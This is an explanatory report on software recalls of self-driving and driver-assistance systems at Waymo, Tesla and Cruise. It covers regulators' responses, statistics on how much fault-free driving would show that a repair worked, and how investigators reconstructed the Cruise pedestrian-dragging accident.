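Waymo had used a restriction as its first remedy in April, when its cars were driving into floodwater. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the event behind that recall. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The fault was in how the car responded to the water, whereas in Phoenix the day before, the software had missed the closure signs.

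Waymo introduced its weather and map limits for faster roads the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company suspended service in Atlanta in May after a car stopped in floodwater.

The Atlanta car may have been on a slower street, outside the limits that Waymo set in April. But the case shows why restrictions are less effective at keeping cars out of floods than off freeways. Waymo can remove a freeway from every route because it stays in the same place, whereas water collects on different streets in each storm, and a forecast or a map can miss one of them. The outcome then depends on how the car responds to the water, which has not changed.

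The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection seemed clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. The Straits Times reports the same outline.

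The car had evidently interpreted the signal correctly, but it had no way to store the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A human driver knows that an order to stop holds until the officer cancels it, even if a passing bus blocks the view. A closed lane calls for similar memory, because a car that has driven through a gap in the cones may detect an empty lane ahead with nothing to mark it as closed. Waymo has not linked the two faults, but engineers testing the freeway repair could check whether the software still treats a lane as closed after the last sign is out of view.

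Waymo sent out the hand-signal update between mid-September and early November, so the repair was complete before the recall began. The Straits Times gives the completion date as 6 November, the day the car on Interstate 280 tried to pass the highway patrol. The update dealt with manual commands at intersections, so the incident is not evidence that it failed. In both cases, however, a Waymo car set off, or tried to, while police were holding traffic back.

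### How many clean miles would be enough

If Waymo repairs the software again, how far the cars must drive without entering a closed lane to show an improvement depends on how often they entered one before. If entries happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so the upper bound on the rate after *n* clean miles is about 3/*n*, as it was earlier for clean trials.

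As a hypothetical example, if the cars entered a closed lane once in every million freeway miles before the repair, a tenfold improvement would mean one entry in ten million miles. The upper bound, 3/*n*, falls to that rate when *n* reaches 30 million miles. Whatever the earlier rate was, the fleet must drive thirty times the old average distance between entries, without a new entry, to show a tenfold improvement.

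If the fleet drove a million freeway miles a week, which is also an assumption, it would take 30 weeks to show a tenfold improvement. Riders had been back on Phoenix freeways for only nine weeks when the autumn count began. Nine million miles with no entries would have been good evidence of some improvement, because the chance of that at the old rate was about one in 8,000. But the upper bound on the new rate would have been one entry in three million miles, which supports a claim of only a threefold improvement.

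The calculation favours Waymo too much, because the entries were not independent. Seven of the 13 entries in the spring recall happened on 18 May and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a line of cones, the next car to reach it will probably misread it too. Seven entries with a shared cause are therefore little better than one for estimating how often such causes arise.

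A rough correction is to count each date as a single event. The 13 entries then become three events, and the assumed rate falls from one in a million miles to one in about 4.3 million. To show a tenfold improvement, the fleet would need to drive 130 million freeway miles without such an event. By May 2026, Waymo had driven 170 million autonomous miles in total, including those on ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times.

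Miles are also a poor unit for this fault, because driving on a freeway with no closures does not test for it. Repeated trips past the same well-marked construction zone are not independent tests either. Waymo could gather evidence faster by counting different closures and deliberately choosing difficult ones, with gaps in the cones, missing signs, night-time lighting and a hazard in the next lane. It can build such scenes in simulation or on a test track, but the result would depend on how well they match the closures that road crews set up.

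### Waymo's safety record and California's ban

Waymo presents its recalls as part of running a growing fleet. A spokesperson told Engadget that the two November recalls were voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The law supports this view because it requires a recall even for a fault already repaired, so a company that looks hard for faults and reports them will have more recalls than one that doesn't. Waymo says its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and points out that the recent entries on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

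Outside analyses give Waymo some support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers, though its researchers warned that differences in reporting make the comparison difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put more cars on the road.

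As with the school buses, crash rates are a poor guide to a rare fault that has not yet hurt anyone. When Waymo announced the June recall, federal data listed four incidents involving its cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone. The six entries in April were evidently missing from those figures, presumably because the cars hit nothing. The lack of collisions in the autumn is only mildly reassuring. If the 11 entries were independent, having no collisions would still be compatible with a true risk of nearly one in four per entry.

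The DMV based its decision on the fault's recurrence and on the people at risk. Groveman said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". He told KQED that the latest incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after 18 May. Waymo had been allowed to restrict its own cars, repair them and decide when they were ready, and the cars had then repeated the fault. A construction worker, unlike a passenger, has not chosen to rely on Waymo's software and gains nothing from its low average crash rate.

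Waymo reacted more slowly in the autumn, which strengthens the DMV's case. In May the company restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In November its cars were still using freeways after eight incidents, and three more entered closed lanes on the 9th. The California order took effect on the 11th. The order and Waymo's wider pause, which covers its other US markets, became public only around 17 November. On this evidence the ban was justified, even if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, because the June remedy had not kept them out of closed lanes and the company could not yet offer another.

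The ban is also narrow. It restricts Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but leaves ordinary streets open. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets. However, rides that avoid freeways can take longer and cost more than Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

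To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to CBS News. The company plans to continue freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. A good driver will take over before the car reaches the cones, so a test in which the car never enters a closed lane may show only that the driver was alert. To judge the software, the DMV would need to know where the car was about to go each time the driver took over.

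## Tesla: one behaviour switched off, another left in place with more warnings

Waymo could take its cars off freeways because it owns them and they need no driver. Tesla sells its cars, and its driver-assistance software steers and controls speed while the owner remains responsible for watching the road. A dangerous fault can therefore lie in how the software drives, in the driver's inattention, or in how the software's driving encourages that inattention. Tesla switched off a driving function in a 2022 recall, but in a much larger recall in 2023 it left the driving behaviour in place and tried to make drivers pay more attention.

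### Seven conditions for a rolling stop

On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent an update to cars in the early-access trial of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, its most advanced driver-assistance software. The update let the cars make a "rolling stop" at all-way stops, where traffic on every road has to stop. The cars slowed down without stopping fully, as many human drivers do at quiet junctions. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, with good visibility. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

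Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. An update due in early February disabled it, and Tesla said that later releases would keep it disabled.

A deliberate, separately coded feature like this is the easiest kind of behaviour to remove. The rolling stop had a switch and a written list of triggers, so engineers knew what to turn off. They did not have to design a replacement, because the cars already made a full stop whenever one of the seven conditions was not met. Testers could check the repair by recreating all seven conditions and seeing whether the car stopped. By contrast, Waymo's engineers could not simply switch off the hazard avoidance that had steered cars into closed lanes.

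Tesla added the rolling stop only by update and never installed it on new cars in the factory, so it was not base behaviour. Tesla wrote that it would "disable" the function and did not mention deleting it, so it may have remained as dormant code. If so, a later release could in principle switch it back on by mistake, as happened with Knight Capital's old trading function.

Disabling the function did not guarantee full stops. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta because they could behave unsafely around intersections, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop as one example. If the rolling-stop function was still off, something else must have caused the incomplete stops.

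### What the Autopilot recall changed

Autopilot is an older and simpler system than FSD. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged.

NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). They excluded 489 for reasons such as another driver being at fault or insufficient data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one, and in the other 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

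NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot, which was easy to engage and did so much of the driving that it gave drivers confidence, and its weak checks on their attention. Tesla could have reduced the mismatch by limiting what Autopilot did, but it chose to supervise drivers more closely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which covers 2,031,220 cars, defines the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Under that definition, the steering and speed control were not defective. Tesla added that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

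NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides the remedy into five parts. The last column of the table is partly inferred from the descriptions.

| Problem | Tesla's change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | An optional setting that also cancels cruise control when the driver overrides the steering | Leaving the setting off, or turning it off again |
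| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Using Autopilot on those roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after engaging it | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Losing attention later in the trip |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the cabin camera | Using Autopilot inattentively until then |
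| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | Ignoring the text |

The second row shows most clearly what Tesla left in place. Tesla says it designed Autosteer for highways with controlled access. It could have blocked the feature on other roads, but it let drivers keep using it there under stricter checks. Owners kept a feature they had paid for and that many presumably used carefully, but the protection depended on how well the car could judge a driver's attention.

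### Twenty crashes after the update

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query on the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes after the update, with no reported injuries. Nine cars hit something in front of them, six lost grip and five crashed after the driver accidentally overrode the steering.

All three types of crash continued after the remedy, in almost the same proportions. Frontal collisions made up 45 per cent of crashes both before and after it, while low-grip crashes went from 31 to 30 per cent and accidental overrides from 24 to 25 per cent. The twenty crashes after the remedy are too few to support firm conclusions, but there is no sign that it worked especially well against any one type. The proportions cannot show whether crashes became rarer overall. To find that out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly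 mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy.

The five override crashes involve the part of the remedy that NHTSA criticised most directly. Before the recall, a driver who nudged the wheel could cancel Autosteer while cruise control kept the car at speed, and might not notice that nobody was steering. The new setting cancels both, so the car slows noticeably and the driver has a reason to take over. But on cars already on the road, the setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. Owners could also switch it off again, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving.

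The testers also covered the cabin camera in cars before and after the update, and could not identify any difference in how the sequence of warnings began. This matters because drivers obscure the camera in ordinary use. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), Tesla's owner's manual warns that camera monitoring will not activate in poor light or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

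NHTSA also complained that Tesla had changed the sensitivity and timing of the monitoring that follows activation, altering part of the remedy within five months. It further objected that Tesla had sent out separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turn lanes without including them in the recall. These updates changed how the cars drove, at least in some situations, while the official remedy dealt with the driver.

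NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 per cent, had the remedy by January 2026. That is far above the usual share for car recalls, but it measures only installation. Digital Trends lists no outcome for the recall query in its timeline, so the query was apparently still open in October 2026, two and a half years after it began.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Nobody has confirmed that from the car's data, and FSD is a different product from Autopilot, so the crash is not evidence about the 2023 remedy. But if the driver's account is true, FSD's monitoring failed to keep him awake in the kind of situation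 that prompted the Autopilot investigation five years earlier.

### Is a wireless update a recall?

When Tesla had to recall FSD Beta in February 2023, its chief executive, Elon Musk, objected to the word "recall", calling it anachronistic and wrong for an over-the-air update. He had a point that the word can mislead owners. For the earlier recall of the rolling-stop function, Tesla planned to post letters to owners on 28 March 2022, weeks after the update was due to start disabling it. The letter was titled *Important Safety Recall*, which could easily have led an owner to expect a visit to the garage.

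NHTSA holds that a safety defect creates the duty to recall, however the repair is delivered. On 25 January 2023 it asked Tesla to address its concerns about FSD Beta "by filing a recall notice", according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). Tesla proposed wireless improvements in the meetings that followed, and eventually filed the notice too. NHTSA raised the same point in its 2024 letter on Autopilot, asking whether Tesla would file a recall for each of the separate updates and, if not, to give its technical or legal basis for not doing so.

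NHTSA does not demand a recall for every software fix, and in two 2026 cases it closed investigations because the danger was low. In April it closed one into Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move their cars around car parks by phone. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that all the incidents involved minor damage and that Tesla had sent out six updates without a recall. Three months later NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

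NHTSA has the better argument, even if a word other than "recall" would confuse fewer owners. Because Tesla filed the Autopilot fix as a recall, the public can read what Tesla promised, how many cars received the fix and why NHTSA doubts that it worked. NHTSA has no recall remedy to check after an ordinary update.

### When one network does the driving

Tesla could switch off the rolling stop because programmers had written it as a distinct function. The company has since replaced much of this kind of code. In the release notes for FSD version 12, from early 2024, Tesla described a single neural network, trained end to end on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. "End to end" means that the network learns to turn camera images into driving commands without passing a list of detected objects to a hand-programmed planner.

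Suppose such a network rolls through stop signs. It may have learned this from clips of human drivers, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Engineers have no list of seven conditions to read, and the car may roll at one junction and stop at another without any engineer being able to say why. The stop sign affects the output through a very large number of weights, which also help the car handle queues, pedestrians and parked lorries.

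Tesla could remove the rolling stops from the training clips, add examples of full stops and retrain the network. That might work well, but it could change how the car behaves elsewhere, for instance by making it hesitate at junctions where it has priority. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid such side effects. Tesla could also add a hand-written check that brakes for every stop sign. The check would be easy to inspect and test, but it would only override the habit without removing it, like the emergency brake on the delivery robot.

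With end-to-end training, a maker can still limit the car's speed, block the feature on certain roads or send out an older version of the whole network. These measures are less precise than turning off one function, because they restrict good driving along with bad.

### The junction in Joppa

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes six crashes in which a car entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of these, the car had first stopped completely. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action "to address the issue at this intersection".

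Neither side has explained publicly what that action was. If Tesla corrected its map of the junction, its cars could still run a red light at another with a similar layout. If it retrained the network on recordings from Joppa, the improvement might carry over to other junctions, or the network might have learned only to recognise that one. An investigator could find out by testing the updated software at similar junctions that Tesla did not use in the repair. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including those before version 12, so the fault at Joppa may not have come from an end-to-end network.

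In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to state the map version at the location of each incident and to describe every relevant update, with the expected and actual reduction in violations. For a retrained network, the actual reduction is the most useful of these details, because even a complete and honest description of the change, such as "we trained it on more red lights", would not let a regulator judge whether the car will stop.

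Tesla has made a similar claim in another investigation, into FSD crashes in fog, glare and dust. It told NHTSA that newer updates would have prevented three of the nine crashes under review, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Even if that is right, it covers only a third of the crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall, and was still requesting data in July.

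The Smart Summon updates suggest how Tesla repairs a network. They improved the cars' detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and their response to moving gates, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The last of the six updates added a second, independent network for detecting objects, according to TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe* (2026), a parts seller's blog post and so a weak source. If it is correct, Tesla dealt with the first network's mistakes by adding a backup, which helps only when the two networks don't make the same mistake.

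On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and reaches no finding. Some of them are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla could not respond to a confirmed fault in them with louder driver alerts, the kind of remedy it used for Autopilot. It could cap the speed with a few lines of ordinary code, if the car can determine where school zones are and when they are active.

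## Cruise: how the accident was investigated and why the fleet was withdrawn

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The taxi belonged to Cruise, and General Motors (GM) owned about 79 per cent of the company. Within a month Cruise had new software that would have kept the car still after the collision. But it never resumed driverless rides, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

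### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

Cruise commissioned two reports on the accident and filed them with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed what the car had done.

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table counts time from the moment the Cruise car hit her. It combines Exponent's measurements with a timeline that Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled from the two reports for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

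| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 mph, rising |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane and walks into the Nissan's | 13.5 mph, rising |
| −4.7 | She stops, because oncoming traffic blocks her way | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
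| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop | Falling |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

Police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault, and Cruise said in a statement releasing the Quinn Emanuel report that its own car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent's measurements make it less certain that the collision was unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had commanded full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before the impact. She had only just landed in the lane by then, so a car that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. But the Nissan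 had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras, and a car that began braking in that interval would have had more room to stop.

Almost five seconds before the impact, the software was predicting paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's, found that neither would, and did not account for what might happen if the woman and the Nissan collided. The car had also accelerated while the woman was still crossing its lane, because a trained network predicted that she would be clear in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that Californian law requires drivers to take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

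A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent allowed two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than a second after that to brake. But according to Exponent, once the car had stopped, an attentive driver would have known that it had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Pulling over with a person underneath

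Cruise had designed its cars to respond to a collision by either staying where they were or pulling out of traffic and stopping in the outermost lane. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. In the months before the accident, residents and officials had criticised Cruise for stranded cars that clogged streets. The manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may still be high. Pulling over to reduce the danger from other traffic makes sense only if moving the car is itself harmless, which is false if someone is underneath.

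The car moved because its software had identified the wrong point of impact. The software worked out where the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the front that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only one raised leg was visible, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and chose the response for a side impact. If it had identified a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

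An error in the map made matters worse. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But the map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough. The car lost track of the woman's identity several times in the last second, but Cruise's collision software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a person, so it needed her position more than her identity. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

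No part of the software had recognised that a person was trapped. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and a malfunction monitor then stopped the car. Without that signal, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while it looked for somewhere to pull over.

Remote staff in Arizona could not have prevented the dragging. The car paused for only a twentieth of a second, so it was already moving when they connected within about five seconds. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help and should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is. The delay would block some lanes unnecessarily, but that is minor compared with driving over someone. Waiting does not guarantee a good decision. The Waymo car in Austin waited for a remote agent, who then gave it the wrong answer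 about a school bus.

### The recall and the new software

On 2 November Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the defect to the Collision Detection Subsystem, the part of the software that detects an impact and selects the response. The defect affected software from October 2021 onwards. The car in the accident was built in February 2023, so pulling over after a misjudged collision was part of its built-in behaviour.

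The remedy was an update to the same subsystem. Cruise said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". The update apparently changed when the software selects the pull-over manoeuvre. Cruise did not say that it had deleted the manoeuvre, which it had good reason to keep for minor collisions. The recall report does not mention the map error, though correcting one label would have helped only at that location.

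Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often the fault might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles in total. At one collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles was about 39 per cent. At one per 100 million it was about 5 per cent, so the accident is more consistent with the higher rate.

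Even the optimistic figure would have mattered for a growing company, because a fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would reach 10 million miles in five weeks and 100 million in less than a year. On the day after the accident, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", an extremely rare event, but Cruise had no estimate of how rare it was. The company kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks.

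### Why the repair did not bring the service back

Cruise learned about the dragging within hours. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath, and more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the briefings and wait for questions.

The plan failed because the engineer's internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or to California's DMV. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions and immediately asked about the car's second movement. Meanwhile, Cruise's press team continued to tell reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

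The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether other Cruise cars would respond safely to an injured pedestrian, and because the company had failed to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre. To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause, show how it had tested its changes and account for the incomplete information. New software could meet only some of these requirements. On 26 October, Cruise paused driverless operations in every city, including those outside California where it was still allowed to drive.

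According to Koopman, Cruise's poor disclosure, rather than the accident, was arguably the main reason the service had to shut down. The sequence of events supports him, but the DMV might have suspended the permits over the car's behaviour alone. It is more certain that openness would have helped Cruise afterwards, when it needed regulators to believe that its repair worked.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no one from the regulators. Its finding on intent became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal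 investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

Two regulators had already penalised the company. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, accused it of withholding information for 15 days. Fortune (2024) reported that the cover-up allegations could lead to a $1.5 million fine and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024. That September, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. The three payments came to about $2.1 million, and all of them concerned what Cruise had told the authorities, not the design of the pull-over manoeuvre.

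### General Motors' decision, and what became of the cars

GM had commercial reasons to reconsider Cruise well before it closed the robotaxi business. Fortune (2024) reported in January that GM was cutting its spending on Cruise to limit losses. When GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It planned to move Cruise's technical work into driver assistance for privately owned cars.

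Cruise's driverless cars came off the road in October 2023 because of the safety failure, and they did not return because of the commercial decision. The two are connected, because Cruise went more than a year without driverless service while Waymo expanded. But GM did not say it had found the repaired software unsafe.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 without answering that question. It had reviewed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts were collisions, and three of the collisions involved injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, cites the recall and says that Cruise had ceased business and no version of its software was still operating on public roads. Cruise had been running the remedy in test cars where a human could intervene, but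 it never showed how the remedy performed in driverless service.

The recall did not require Cruise to destroy any cars. They were modified Chevrolet Bolts that Cruise or GM owned, so there were no outside owners to notify or compensate. WIRED reported in 2025 that GM was using some of them again to develop driver-assistance systems, with trained drivers on highways in Michigan, Texas and the San Francisco Bay Area. It is unclear how many of the 950 cars GM kept, stored or scrapped.

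The Origin, a van that Cruise and GM had designed without a steering wheel or pedals, never entered regular service. GM halted its production after the accident, according to a headline in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. In July 2024 GM shelved the van in favour of a new version of the Bolt. It cited lower costs per vehicle and uncertainty about whether regulators would approve the Origin's unusual design, reasons that had little to do with the collision software.

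### How investigators reconstruct a robot's decision

Exponent inspected the car and read its 19 work orders. One was from the morning of the accident, when the car had requested a recalibration of its right front camera. Technicians cleaned the sensors, ran calibration tests and closed the job before noon. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, which means the car dragged the woman while every part was working as designed. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design itself cannot handle the situation.

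Exponent next put all the recordings on one clock, with zero at the first contact, to align the camera images with the car's speed, steering, wheel rotation and internal decisions. The investigators could then compare the video with the software's log. The video showed the woman in front of the car when the log recorded her at the side, and that difference led them to the error.

Investigators test whether an error mattered by working out what would have happened without it. If the software had logged a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. If the map had been labelled correctly, the software would apparently have accepted the place where the car had already stopped. Either correction could have prevented the dragging. Exponent called the collision error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. The distinction matters for repairs because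 the collision error could recur on any street.

Engineers can also replay the recorded sensor data through new software. The replay is reliable until the new software makes a different decision. After that, a simulator has to generate the data, because the car would have been somewhere else and the people around it might have reacted differently. Cruise's claim that the updated car would have stayed still is comparatively easy to check this way, because the decision came within a twentieth of a second of the stop. A claim that the update would prevent most similar accidents depends much more on how well the simulator models accidents that have never happened.

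All this work depended on Cruise. The police could have impounded the car, but they let the company take it back to its premises in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and documents, which it examined with a tool Cruise had built, and warned that it could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness. The public version of its report has long redactions, including much of the account of how the car chose its response. Koopman recommends reading both reports as the most favourable account of Cruise that their contents allow. They still damage the company, so their admissions are more credible than their excuses.

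### Crash reports and black boxes

Regulators often learn of a crash from the company involved. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires makers and operators of automated driving systems to report certain crashes if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At the time of the accident, Cruise had to file a report within a day and send an update after ten days. The form required a written description of events before, during and after the crash.

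Cruise left this work to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. A deputy general counsel who did know approved the first report, which omitted it. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It described the dragging only in the 30-day report, after GM had urged a closer review. NHTSA had the full video from the first afternoon, so leaving the dragging out of the reports did not hide it from investigators for long. But a regulator that handles hundreds of reports will often rely on the description to decide which videos to watch.

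The order also covers only crashes. NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise after two crash reports and two social media videos of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks without hitting them. Near misses are more common than injuries and could expose a fault earlier, but the public often has to report them.

An event recorder can preserve evidence that a company might otherwise overlook or withhold. Aircraft have carried them for decades, and most new cars have a simple version that stores speed, braking and other basic data around a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording period before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds for manufacturers that install these recorders. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a log of when the system was switched on or off and when it signalled the driver to take over. That log can show whether the driver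 or the system was in control, but not why the software acted as it did.

California goes further and requires autonomous cars to store their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that no one can overwrite. In the Cruise accident, this data would have included the Nissan, the woman's fall and the late braking. The rule would not have required a record of the dragging, which began almost two seconds after the impact. Cruise's car recorded the dragging anyway, but a robot built only to meet the minimum might not.

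Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible innovation, proposed a broader recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators can find out why it acted as it did. In 2022, they and their colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots. A useful record from the Cruise car would have included where the software located the woman, the side of impact it inferred, the map label it used, the manoeuvre it chose and the software version.

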